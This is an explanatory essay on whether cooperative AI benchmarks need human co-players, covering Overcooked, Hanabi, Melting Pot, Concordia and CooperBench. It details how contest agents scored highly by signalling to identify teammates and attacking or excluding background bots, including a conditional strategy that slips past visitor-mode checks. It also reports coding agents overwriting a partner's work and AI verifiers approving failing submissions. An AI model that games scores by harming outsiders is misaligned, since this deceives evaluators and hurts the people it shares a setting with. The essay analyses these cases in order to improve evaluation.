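# Whether cooperative AI benchmarks should require evaluation with human co-players

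## What cooperative AI benchmarks measure and who plays the other parts

Cooperative AI studies artificial agents that have to get along with others, whether people or programs. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are standard tests that put every agent through the same situations and score it. A test of cooperation needs other participants, called the agent's co-players. In most cooperative benchmarks, all the co-players are programs, which makes the benchmark agent-only. Programs cost little to run, and another laboratory can run exactly the same ones. But developers expect many of the agents being tested to work with people eventually, which raises the question of whether cooperative benchmarks should require human co-players.

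### Policies, rewards and payoffs

Most agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training shifts it towards actions that have brought more reward. The resulting policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and a benchmark score is usually the total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

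An agent in training needs a partner, and the most convenient one is a copy of itself, an approach called self-play. Self-play has worked very well in competitive games such as Go, where programs trained this way went on to beat human experts. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why it might fail in cooperation.

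In the first game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent assumes a perfect opponent and takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points. The human opponent makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. The second is a common-payoff game, meaning that all players receive the same reward, so nobody has a reason to cheat and the only difficulty is coordination. The agent assumes a perfect partner and takes the branch where both could get 8 points. The human partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result available. The agent benefits when an opponent makes a mistake, but a teammate's mistake hurts everyone, most of all when the agent's plan didn't allow for it.

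In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player always earns more points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn fewer if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

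### Four settings

Most of the evidence on human and artificial co-players comes from a few games. The most used is Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues' simplified research version of a commercial video game. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then dish up and deliver the soup. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. How they need to coordinate depends on the floor plan. In one kitchen, a counter separates the cooks, so neither can serve a soup alone. In another, passing onions across the central counter is faster than carrying them around it, but only if the partner understands the plan. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners.

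Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which everyone can see all the hands except their own. The team tries to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. A player can use a turn to tell a teammate which of that teammate's cards have a particular colour or number, but hints are limited, and good teams infer a lot from why a player chose one hint over another. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) uses it to test language models.

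Melting Pot is a suite of social games from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Each test scenario combines a substrate (the map, objects and rules) with a background population of bots that the agents under test have never met. The agents under test are called the focal population, and the main score averages only their rewards. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) describes more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. Most are mixed-motive games, in which players might share an orchard or defend painted territory from their neighbours. The suite also includes versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the shared kitchen.

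Concordia moves such games into language. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a software library in which language-model agents write in plain English what they want to do. A program called the Game Master, after the narrator in tabletop role-playing games, decides what happens and tells each agent what it can observe. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest built with it. The agents had to agree on a pub with friends, haggle over prices, decide whether to join a strike, negotiate an alliance between two villages, and play dilemmas on a reality show.

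### Why the co-players are part of the test

S(a, b) is the average score when agent a plays with partner b. Self-play training raises S(a, a), the agent's score when it plays with a copy of itself. A benchmark reports S(a, b) for a partner b that its designers chose, or the average over a pool of partners. Self-play training does not guarantee that this score will be close to S(a, a).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's score depends heavily on the choice of b. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects earn the following total points, depending on the co-player.

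| Co-player | Agent that always cooperates | Agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Cooperates first, then copies the agent's last move | 30 | 14 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |

The two agents are the same in every row, but their ranking depends on the co-player. A benchmark with only the first or third co-player would rank the defector first. With only the second, the cooperator scores more than twice as much as the defector.

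Something similar happens in common-payoff games, where no one is trying to exploit anyone. Bard and colleagues trained a group of Hanabi agents separately and then paired them up. In the two-player game, each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. With one another, their scores fell sharply, and some agents got essentially zero with every partner but their own copy. Differences in how they used hints explain much of this. One agent gave colour hints to signal that the teammate's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the different colours to indicate which card the teammate should play. Either code works well between two players who share it. Such failures are convention mismatches, in which the partners have different habits but neither intends to exclude the other.

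Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, describe play with unfamiliar teammates, especially people, as still unsolved, even though a 2019 method they cite already averaged 24.61 points out of 25 in self-play. Working well with a partner never met in training is usually called zero-shot coordination. Dizdarević and colleagues reserve that term for partners trained by the same method and otherwise speak of "ad-hoc teamplay". Much of the Overcooked literature uses "zero-shot coordination" for any new partner, which is the more useful sense when the partner may be a person.

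Sometimes the developer cannot know who the partners will be. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a self-driving car manufacturer. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or so common that they mostly meet each other, and the mix could change from day to day. A driving policy that suits one mix may be useless in another. Choosing a benchmark's co-players therefore means guessing whom the agent will meet.

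### Who can fill the other seats

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, call people a "perfect" type of evaluation partner, because no agent has trained with them and they are the partners an agent will have in actual use. But a developer who wants to test a new version every week cannot keep calling people back. The nearest substitute is a human proxy, a program built from records of human play, usually by behavioural cloning, which means training it to copy the recorded actions.

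Self-play agents take even fewer resources to produce. Researchers train several from different random seeds and reserve some as test partners, or they pair agents from rival training methods, which is called cross-play. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a typical current pool of six partners for Overcooked: one from self-play, four from methods that train with a population of partners, and one clone of human play. The weakness of such pools is that the partners can be too similar. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of self-play agents trained from different seeds and found them much alike, so an agent trained with one set is in effect already familiar with the other.

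Rule-based bots follow hand-written instructions, and they can be excellent players without playing like humans. Of the Hanabi bots that Bard and colleagues describe, FireFlower follows conventions of the kind people use, while HatBot uses modular arithmetic to pack advice for every teammate into a single hint. Such bots can also be brittle. When the researchers teamed their trained agents with a third bot, SmartBot, it crashed in every game because the agents made moves that its rules assumed no one would make.

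Random agents, which have learned nothing, are the least skilled co-players. Testing with them shows little beyond whether an agent can get anything done with an incompetent partner.

User simulators are the newest common kind of co-player. Researchers prompt a language model to act as the human, and the agent under test deals with it as it would with a customer or colleague. Vezhnevets and colleagues proposed simulated users for testing apps and AI assistants, arguing that the usual methods with real people are often expensive and hard to scale. They acknowledged that researchers had no agreed standard for judging when such simulations carry over to real life. The background characters in the Concordia contest are similar. Smith and colleagues modelled them on familiar patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do.

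Wang and colleagues graded most of these options side by side, but not user simulators. The "adaptable agents" are agents produced by competing methods for zero-shot coordination.

| Co-player | Reproducible | Cost | Easy to extend to new games | Unlike the training partners | Varied in style and skill | Can match partners in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | High | Not graded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
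| Human proxies | Yes | Medium | Weak | Yes | No | No |
| Self-play agents | Yes | Low | Strong | No | No | No |
| Adaptable agents | Yes | Low | Moderate | No | No | No |
| Rule-based bots | Yes | High | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random agents | Yes | Low | Strong | Yes | No | No |

The paper that assigns these grades also proposes a further kind of partner, bots trained with extra rewards for particular behaviours, and gives it the best mark in every column. Some of the other marks look generous. Rule-based bots get a "yes" for variety, although the paper's appendix concedes that hand-written rules may not provide enough of it. Their "yes" for matching deployment seems to mean that a designer could write a bot to suit the deployment. Whether that bot resembles a person depends on the designer, as HatBot shows. The "yes" for people assumes that the people in the study resemble those who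 will use the agent.

Still, the broad pattern is believable. The two high-cost kinds of partner are the only ones that can match deployment. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by building artificial partners with limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. Their behaviour falls in a similar region to that of real players but does not reproduce the full variation between players. Whether training with them helps an agent work with people has not yet been tested.

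Many researchers now use several kinds of partner in one study, though not equally. Zhang and colleagues tested their Overcooked agents with independently trained agents, with a human proxy and with 73 people from Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. The tests with other agents covered the five standard kitchens and 100 computer-generated ones, while the people played in two kitchens.

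*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) divides its tests into "AI–AI" and "human–AI" evaluation, and it counts tests with a cloned human proxy as "human–AI". A result can therefore be labeled human–AI coordination even though no human played the game.

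## The argument for requiring human co-players, premise by premise

A modest requirement would let researchers use the label "human–AI" only for tests in which a person played. Researchers without such tests would not have to recruit anyone. Other possible requirements are much stricter, so two people who disagree about whether benchmarks should "require" human co-players may be thinking of different requirements.

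### What "require" can mean

The word could refer to at least four rules:

- A naming rule: a test without human co-players does not count as a cooperative AI benchmark.
- A publication rule: researchers may not publish a score from a cooperative benchmark unless they have also tested the agent with people.
- A claims rule: researchers may publish any score, but may not say that an agent cooperates with people unless they have tested it with people.
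- A deployment rule: developers must test an agent with people before they release it to work with people.

An objection can defeat one of these rules but not another. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI coding agents related jobs in the same software project and checked whether their work fitted together. The agents had to divide the work, exchange messages and keep their promises. This is cooperation in the ordinary sense, so a naming rule that excluded CooperBench for its lack of people would be hard to defend. But if a company advertised a high CooperBench score as proof that its agent works well with human programmers, the claims rule would still apply. The objection that agents can cooperate with each other would not help the company, because its claim is about people. The paper's subtitle, *Why Coding Agents Cannot be Your Teammates Yet*, treats the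 agents' failure to work with each other as a failure to work with the reader.

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, a position paper, defines evaluation as a mapping from evidence to judgments and notes that interactive benchmarks differ in which claims their results support. Under that definition, a publication rule requires everyone to provide more evidence, while a claims rule only limits the judgments researchers may draw from the evidence they have.

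### The four premises

The argument for human co-players has four premises:

1. Benchmarks steer research.
2. The agents will meet people.
3. Success with programs does not establish success with people.
4. No cheaper test closes that gap.

The conclusion is that people must be in the test.

The claims rule needs only premises 3 and 4, because a claim that an agent cooperates with people is about people whether or not benchmarks steer research. The deployment rule also needs premise 2 to hold for the agent in question.

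The naming and publication rules need all four premises, but the premises alone don't justify them. Premise 1 is about the whole set of benchmarks a field uses. If too few of them include people, researchers could add some that do, so it doesn't follow that every benchmark must. The two position papers discussed next both recommend much more testing with people, but neither proposes a naming or publication rule.

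### Premise 1: benchmarks steer research

Most benchmarks outside cooperative AI score a model's answers to questions, with no partner involved. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that benchmarks direct research, and that testing without people directs research towards replacing people. They want the field to "increasingly use" centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They expect these tests to shift development towards AI that augments people, and to be harder and more realistic than existing ones. Evaluators could also directly measure whether a system is helpful or its behaviour is easy to interpret.

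*AI should not be an imitation game*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page for the same project, describes the design in more detail. An evaluator has to specify who the human is, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. For a model *i*, the score is Y = fᵢ(K, L), where K is the model's budget of computation or text and L is the minutes of human time. The person alone scores fᵢ(0, L) and the model alone scores fᵢ(K, 0), so fᵢ(K, L) − fᵢ(0, L) is how much the model helps the person.

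In a hypothetical example, a person working alone for half an hour scores 50. Model A scores 70 alone and 72 with the person, while model B scores 60 alone and 85 with the person. A solo benchmark ranks A first, but a centaur evaluation ranks B first because B raises the person's score by 35 points and A raises it by 22. If benchmarks steer research, a field that uses only the solo test will put its effort into models like A.

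Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They criticise what they call the "Replacement Paradigm", in which researchers consider a problem solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline. By their account, Haupt and Brynjolfsson mainly want an economy in which human labour stays relevant. Kulveit and colleagues also expect team evaluation to bring out useful abilities that current benchmarks neglect, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty, adapting to a partner's expertise and helping the partner learn.

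The evidence for premise 1 is weaker than its popularity suggests. Kulveit and colleagues support it by citing the report on ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. The wide use of Overcooked shows that a benchmark can attract researchers, but not that it changes what companies build. The premise would be doubtful if agents had become steadily better at working with people during years when no prominent benchmark measured that ability, perhaps because customers demanded the improvement.

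Applying these two papers to cooperative AI also takes some care. Both mainly criticise tests in which the AI has no partner, whereas CooperBench and Melting Pot already reward some of the abilities the papers promote. Kulveit and colleagues also define a human–AI team as working towards a common objective, which fits common-payoff games like Overcooked but not a person haggling with an agent over a price, where each side wants something different. Requiring human co-players in mixed-motive games therefore needs further reasons.

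Kulveit and colleagues also answer the complaint that such work isn't "pure" AI research and belongs to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They reply that collaboration raises hard machine-learning problems, such as building agents that adapt to their partners, explain decisions to collaborators and learn from new kinds of human feedback. They add that intelligence is often clearest in interaction. This is a convincing case for machine-learning researchers building the agents, but a weaker one for their testing them, since a group with no experience of human studies could hand that part to specialists. The complaint hardly matters for the claims rule, because a claim about people needs the same evidence whichever department collects it.

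### Premise 2: the agents will meet people

This premise is true of only some agents. Developers could check it for a particular agent by looking at where it will work and who else will be there. Many AI systems now split a job among several agents, with one planning, another doing the work and a third checking it. An agent in the middle of such a chain may exchange messages only with programs. Testing it with a human co-player would make the test less realistic, which counts against a publication rule that covers every cooperative benchmark.

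Much AI use still involves people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic's index of how people use its models, which classified 52% of tasks as augmenting a human, up from 47% in 2025. That figure covers only one company's users and relies on automatic classification, so it is at best a rough guide to where cooperative agents will be deployed.

An agent that mostly meets other agents may still meet people when it matters. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which they agree need thorough testing on their own. Human drivers share the road with these cars, operators monitor the fleets, and a driver may have to take over when the system reaches its limits. A benchmark could copy this mix of encounters and still hide poor performance with people. If an agent scores 90 in the 95% of encounters that involve programs and 20 in the 5% that involve people, its average is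 86.5. Assessing how it treats people requires a separate score for those encounters.

### Premise 3: success with programs does not establish success with people

Khatua and colleagues hold that human–AI and agent–agent collaboration rely on the same coordination abilities. If so, a good agent-only benchmark might measure what matters for both, and premise 3 would be much weaker.

Each of CooperBench's 652 tasks starts from one version of a real open-source project. Two agents each get a feature to add. They work in separate virtual machines and cannot see each other's instructions, but they can send messages at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if everything passes. For comparison, a single agent gets both features to implement. These are the success rates for the five models, all from 2025:

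| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Stronger models have since replaced these, so the reasons for the drop are of more lasting interest than the scores. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts by hand. In 42%, one agent clearly said what it was doing and the other ignored this. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% communication broke down, for example when a direct question got no answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a case in which one agent warned that a planned change would cause a conflict. The other acknowledged the concern but made the change anyway, overwriting its partner's work. The theory is appealing largely because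 human colleagues would presumably find this behaviour just as unhelpful.

The version of the paper for an October 2026 conference adds pairs of human developers. Khatua and colleagues report that these pairs solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same coordination constraints, while agent pairs solved 3 out of 10. So splitting the work does not by itself make a pair fail. But no pair combined a developer with an agent. Such a pair might do as badly as two agents if the agent ignores what the developer tells it, or nearly as well as two developers if the developer notices the agent's mistakes and works around them. The agent pairs' score doesn't show which would happen, because every agent in those pairs also had a poor teammate.

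The theory and premise 3 could also both be true. Perhaps nobody can be a good teammate without keeping track of a partner's plans and keeping promises. An agent that lacks these abilities would then fail with both programs and people. But premise 3 is about agents that succeed with programs, and such an agent might have all the shared abilities and still confuse people because it follows unfamiliar conventions.

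Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that developers train models to be wary of statements they can't check, which seems to conflict with the theory. Such wariness is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead the model, but two agents in separate workspaces must rely on each other's reports about files they can't see. If they are right, a habit that helps an agent deal with some people harms its work with other agents. Training it to trust its partners more might then raise its CooperBench score but also make it easier for people to deceive.

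Some evidence from Hanabi suggests that people use information that certain bots neglect. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often a player's cards should fail if the player relied only on the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 26.2 percentage points in games between people, 16.4 for people playing with bots, and −0.6 in games between bots.

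That last figure comes from simple rule-based bots that mostly played cards they knew to be safe, so it is weak evidence about today's language models. A positive gap also doesn't prove that the players share a convention. The comparison among human players is more informative. People took similar literal risks with three bots, but their failure rate ranged from 14.4% to 34.4% depending on the bot. Their gaps were larger with the two bots that chose hints by reasoning about intent than with the one that didn't. A benchmark in which bots play only safe cards would give an agent little credit for hinting in a way that people can use.

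A person may also behave differently when the partner is an AI. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses computer permissions to enforce three roles. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit the files, an executor edits them from a summary, and a verifier approves or rejects the result. In the human study, people paired with agents often lapsed into quick approval, while all-human teams spent more effort finding and passing on information that someone lacked. Careless approval also appeared in the agent-only tests, where AI verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests. The results therefore lend some support to both sides, because an agent-only test can reveal careless approval but can't show how much a particular agent encourages it in a human partner. The human study is also small, with 40 sessions divided among people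 working alone, with agents and with each other.

A direct test of the theory would rank a dozen or more agents by how well they work with other agents, then pair each with human developers on the same tasks. If the two rankings agreed, and kept agreeing for new agents and new kinds of work, premise 3 would be much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues propose part of such an experiment. They would compare how a person alone, an AI alone, and a person and an AI working together, in real time or asynchronously, fix real software problems. Adding pairs of agents would test whether agent-only scores predict how well agents work with people.

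### Premise 4: no cheaper test closes the gap

Even if agent-only scores don't carry over to people, something cheaper than a human study might predict the result. The obvious candidates are user simulators and human proxies, such as the Hanabi programs that Dizdarević and colleagues built from human games. Just one of these would refute the premise if it could predict how well people do with agents its builders had never seen, including agents trained to score well with it.

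Advocates of human testing allow some use of simulated people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists "simulated humans" among the possible participants in a centaur evaluation, although it acknowledges that no simulator of people is widely trusted yet. Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated people for rapid screening but not in place of real participants. They expect current language-model simulators to underrepresent human biases, tiredness, emotions and the variety among users, but hope that heavier use will push researchers to study and improve them. On this view, premise 4 describes current simulators, and any rule based on it should be reviewed as simulators improve.

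Benchmarks with human co-players still need measurements that are easy to collect at scale. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that their proposal is "just HCI", and that AI researchers could borrow existing methods from human-computer interaction. They reply that the field's validated measures of trust, mental effort and shared awareness depend on surveys, trained observers or asking people to think aloud. None of these methods scales to a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Evaluators would need to estimate these qualities from activity logs, after first showing that the estimates are valid. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this problem is unsolved, and expect strong benchmarks to create an incentive to improve team performance in other ways in the meantime. The problem is smaller in games such as Hanabi, where a team's score is calculated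 the same way whether or not a person is playing, although the score doesn't measure whether the person trusted the agent or enjoyed the game.

Agapiou and colleagues, who designed Melting Pot, defend simulation on different grounds. They describe a field divided between researchers who make AI more capable and researchers who study its effects on society, and the second group is often consulted only after a system exists. Simulated societies, they argue, would let the first group think about social consequences much earlier. They compare this approach to economists' models of many interacting agents, except that the agents in Melting Pot learn.

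This is a good argument against a publication rule. A researcher with a half-finished learning algorithm can use Melting Pot in routine testing to find out that its agents strip a shared orchard bare when unfamiliar bots join them, and recruiting people to confirm that makes little sense. But the argument doesn't show that bots can replace people later on, and Agapiou and colleagues themselves say that measuring the consequences of AI in the real world will always be desirable.

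Early filtering can also remove agents that would cooperate well with people. A developer who drops every agent that does badly with unfamiliar bots will usually drop poor cooperators. But an agent trained on human games of Hanabi could fail completely with HatBot, which gives arithmetical hints, and still be a good partner for the people it learned from.

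## How an agent-only score can reward leaving outsiders out

In a mixed-motive game, a group of agents can raise its own rewards by cooperating internally while withholding benefits from outsiders or harming them. A benchmark that counts only the group's rewards will give this exclusion a high score, as if it were successful cooperation. This is a different problem from a convention mismatch, and it would support premise 3 if the outsiders in real use were people. The best-documented case comes from Melting Pot and results from how the suite calculates its main score.

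### How Melting Pot calculates its score

A Melting Pot test, as Leibo and colleagues describe it, has four steps.

1. Researchers train a focal population on a substrate. They can use the substrate as much as they like and choose any training method, but their agents never meet the background population.
2. The evaluator picks a scenario, which fixes how many places go to focal agents and how many to bots.
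3. The evaluator fills those places by drawing at random from each population, then runs the episode. The agents get no further training.
4. The evaluator averages the focal players' rewards over many episodes.

Because the draws are independent, researchers can't decide in advance that one agent will clean a river while another picks apples, so each agent must be able to do whichever job the others leave undone.

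A scenario is in resident mode when focal players outnumber bots. It usually tests whether the group keeps cooperating when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, bots are the majority, and the scenario often tests whether a newcomer can pick up local customs. Leibo and colleagues also describe a universalization mode with no bots, where copies of a single focal policy fill every place to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

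The main score is the focal per-capita return. With N players, m of them focal, it is

(1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here Rᵢ is player i's total reward in an episode, and E[Rᵢ] is its expected value over the random draws of players and chance events in the game. The switch cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, so the sum excludes the bots' rewards. The bots still influence the score, because their behaviour affects what the focal players earn.

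Agapiou and colleagues had sensible reasons for this choice. They wanted a clear measure for comparing algorithms across the whole suite, and many reasonable-sounding alternatives fail in some of the games. The obvious one, adding up everyone's rewards, fails in the suite's zero-sum games, because the total there is always zero, however well or badly anyone plays.

Both Melting Pot papers also anticipate the drawback. For practical applications, they propose extra measures from the same test runs. One is the background return, the average reward of the bots, which might indicate how the agents would affect people. Another is the inequality among the bots' rewards, which would show whether the bots share a benefit or harm evenly.

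### Three players and 30 units

Suppose two focal agents and one bot share an orchard that yields 30 units of fruit.

| What the focal agents do | Rewards (focal, focal, bot) | Focal per-capita return | Total | Background return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share equally | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Shut the bot out | 15, 15, 0 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Fight the bot off and ruin 6 units | 12, 12, 0 | 12 | 24 | 0 |

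Shutting the bot out raises the main score from 10 to 15. The total stays at 30, so it wouldn't reveal the problem, even though this game isn't zero-sum. Only the background return, which falls from 10 to 0, shows that the bot now gets nothing.

The last row shows that exclusion can raise the focal agents' score even when it wastes units. They score higher than they would by sharing whenever they keep more than 20 units between them. They could therefore take the bot's 10 units, destroy almost all of them, and still outrank agents that shared.

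### What visitor mode can catch

The focal agents in the orchard were in the majority. In visitor mode, a single focal agent would face two bots, which seems likely to discourage bullying. Suppose the two bots share with a peaceful visitor but drive off one that attacks them, and the benchmark weights the two modes equally.

| Focal policy | Resident mode | Visitor mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
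| Always shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always attacks outsiders | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Attacks outsiders only when a teammate is present | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |

Visitor mode catches the agent that always attacks, if the bots fight back. It misses the agent that behaves well when alone but attacks outsiders when it has support, which gets the highest average score of the three. Universalization mode also misses this agent, because when every player is a copy of the same policy, there are no outsiders to attack, so everyone shares and gets 10.

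To bully outsiders successfully, an agent has to know which players are its teammates. In 2023, contestants found ways to do this even though their agents saw only a small part of the map and could not message each other.

### The 2023 Melting Pot Contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on a competition with four substrates:

- Clean Up, for seven players, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river.
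- Allelopathic Harvest, for 16, where players plant berries and benefit from agreeing on a colour.
- Territory: Rooms, for nine, where players earn rewards by claiming walls and can also break walls and eliminate each other.
- A version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for eight, in which players collect tokens for cooperation or defection before they meet.

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". They ranked the entries by focal per-capita return, which measures only the first half. To connect the two halves, they chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals while promoting everyone's welfare. But in such a scenario, an agent may be able to do even better at others' expense, as in the orchard.

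Designers first decided how each bot should behave and chose rewards to produce that behaviour, such as a reward for cleaning. They then trained the bot by reinforcement learning. For more complicated bots, they trained a network to pursue several goals and wrote a short script to switch between them. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning. Finally, they ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected any that didn't behave as intended. The resulting bots included altruists, free riders, and "grim reciprocators" that cooperate until someone defects on them and defect from then on. These social types are recognisable, but they come from designers' ideas rather than records of human play.

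Contestants could practise on 22 public scenarios. For the final ranking, the organisers ran entries from 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes per entry. They scaled the scores so that the best earlier baseline scored 1.0, and eight teams beat it.

The organisers found that teams with high focal returns often had poor background returns, which measure how well the bots did. The problem was worst among entries that followed hand-written rules, including the winner.

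The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules for each substrate. In Territory: Rooms, its agents begin with a fixed sequence of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, and they treat any neighbour that doesn't perform the same sequence as a bot. They then take unclaimed walls and walls that bots have claimed, and from time step 70 they break through walls to reach more. If they can get to a bot, they try to bring it within firing range. Agents that meet for the first time later in the episode fire the claiming beam to identify themselves. Bots might fire it by accident, so the agents treat any player that fires it more than eight times as a bot, because an agent has only eight other players to signal to.

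This is the conditional policy from the orchard, written in code. Another of the top six teams, rookie, had the same idea as the winner and combined a neural network with pre-defined strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it wanted its agents to cooperate with each other but to cooperate only weakly with everyone else, or defect against them. In the berry game, its agents were supposed to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could recognise one another, but the team mixed up the codes for red and blue and did badly in that game.

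Trivedi and colleagues also describe a recorded episode that closely resembles the 30-unit example, in which two focal agents coordinate to kill the only bot present and then divide the territory between themselves. In a Clean Up episode, the focal agents line up to identify one another, start cleaning so that a reciprocating bot will join in, and then leave to eat apples while the bot cleans. The organisers don't regard this second case as necessarily antisocial, but the focal agents benefit from the bot's work.

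This is good evidence that the score can reward exclusion, though it doesn't show how much of the winners' advantage came from it. A low background return can have innocent causes. In one public Territory scenario, an aggressive bot visits the focal group, and killing it could be self-defence. In another, the visiting bot does nothing, so killing it could not be. The overall comparison of focal and background returns mixes such cases. The winners' account of their code is stronger evidence, because their rules for approaching and attacking apply to background players in general, whether or not those players have done any harm.

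The organisers had expected reinforcement-learning agents not to exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and they hadn't planned for hand-written rules, whose writers could look for loopholes. They concluded that ranking teams separately on each substrate would have stopped anyone from winning by excelling on only a few, and that the held-out scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones. They also thought that several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. Melting Pot's designers had proposed the background return as a secondary measure two years before the contest, but the contest didn't use it in the ranking.

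The contest report defines social welfare as the sum of all players' rewards, which would have missed the simplest form of exclusion in the orchard, where the total stays at 30. The report also mentions two measures that would expose it. Nash welfare, the product of the rewards, is 1,000 when the players share and 0 when they shut the bot out. Rawlsian welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the reward of the worst-off player, which drops from 10 to 0. However, Nash welfare stops making sense when rewards can be negative, as they are for someone in most zero-sum games.

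### What the winners were good at

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest data to investigate which abilities contributed to the scores. The organisers had tagged each scenario with the social skills it seemed to require. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate tags and those that weren't associated with lower scores, which left seven, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions.

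Their model gives each entry an ability θ for each of seven demands and a "base chance" ρ, which is how well it does on a demand that is absent. The predicted score for a scenario is the product of seven factors, one per demand. Each factor is θ if the scenario makes that demand and ρ if it doesn't. The researchers then find the values of θ and ρ that best fit the real scores.

A made-up example shows how an entry with less social skill can score higher. Entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.5, while entry B has a base chance of 0.90 and a reciprocity of 0.8. In a scenario with no social demands, A's predicted score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, and B's is 0.48. In a scenario that demands reciprocity, B leads by 0.43 to 0.37. If a contest has equal numbers of both kinds of scenario, A wins with an average of 0.53 to B's 0.45.

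The actual entries followed a similar pattern. High scorers had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well when a scenario made no prosocial demands. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Several entries that relied on learning also had high base chances, so the pattern wasn't limited to hand-written rules. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

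The ability estimates are imprecise for tags that few scenarios carried, and the researchers interpreted profiles only for entries that the model could predict reasonably well. The estimates also come entirely from focal returns, so an entry counts as good at reciprocity if its own rewards hold up when a scenario calls for reciprocity. Because an ability profile doesn't directly measure how the entry's partners fared, it can't replace the background return.

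### The 2024 Concordia Contest

Many of the same organisers ran the next year's contest, which used language-model agents in Concordia, and tried to make exclusion unprofitable. Smith and colleagues wanted "cooperation-eliciting" scenarios, in which an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. An orchard where two players can profit by excluding a third would fail that condition.

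Their general protocol instead bases an agent's score on the proportion of players who cooperate jointly, and the designers decide in advance which strategies count as cooperative. Agents that shut someone out would lose points, provided the designers had classed that as uncooperative.

The contest itself stayed closer to the old method. A language model scored each agent on how events turned out for that agent, and the organisers relied on the scenarios to ensure that a good individual result reflected cooperation. They say that defecting offered short-term gains but typically led to worse results for both the individual and the group. That allows for exceptions, and the ranking had no separate measure of co-players' welfare to reveal them.

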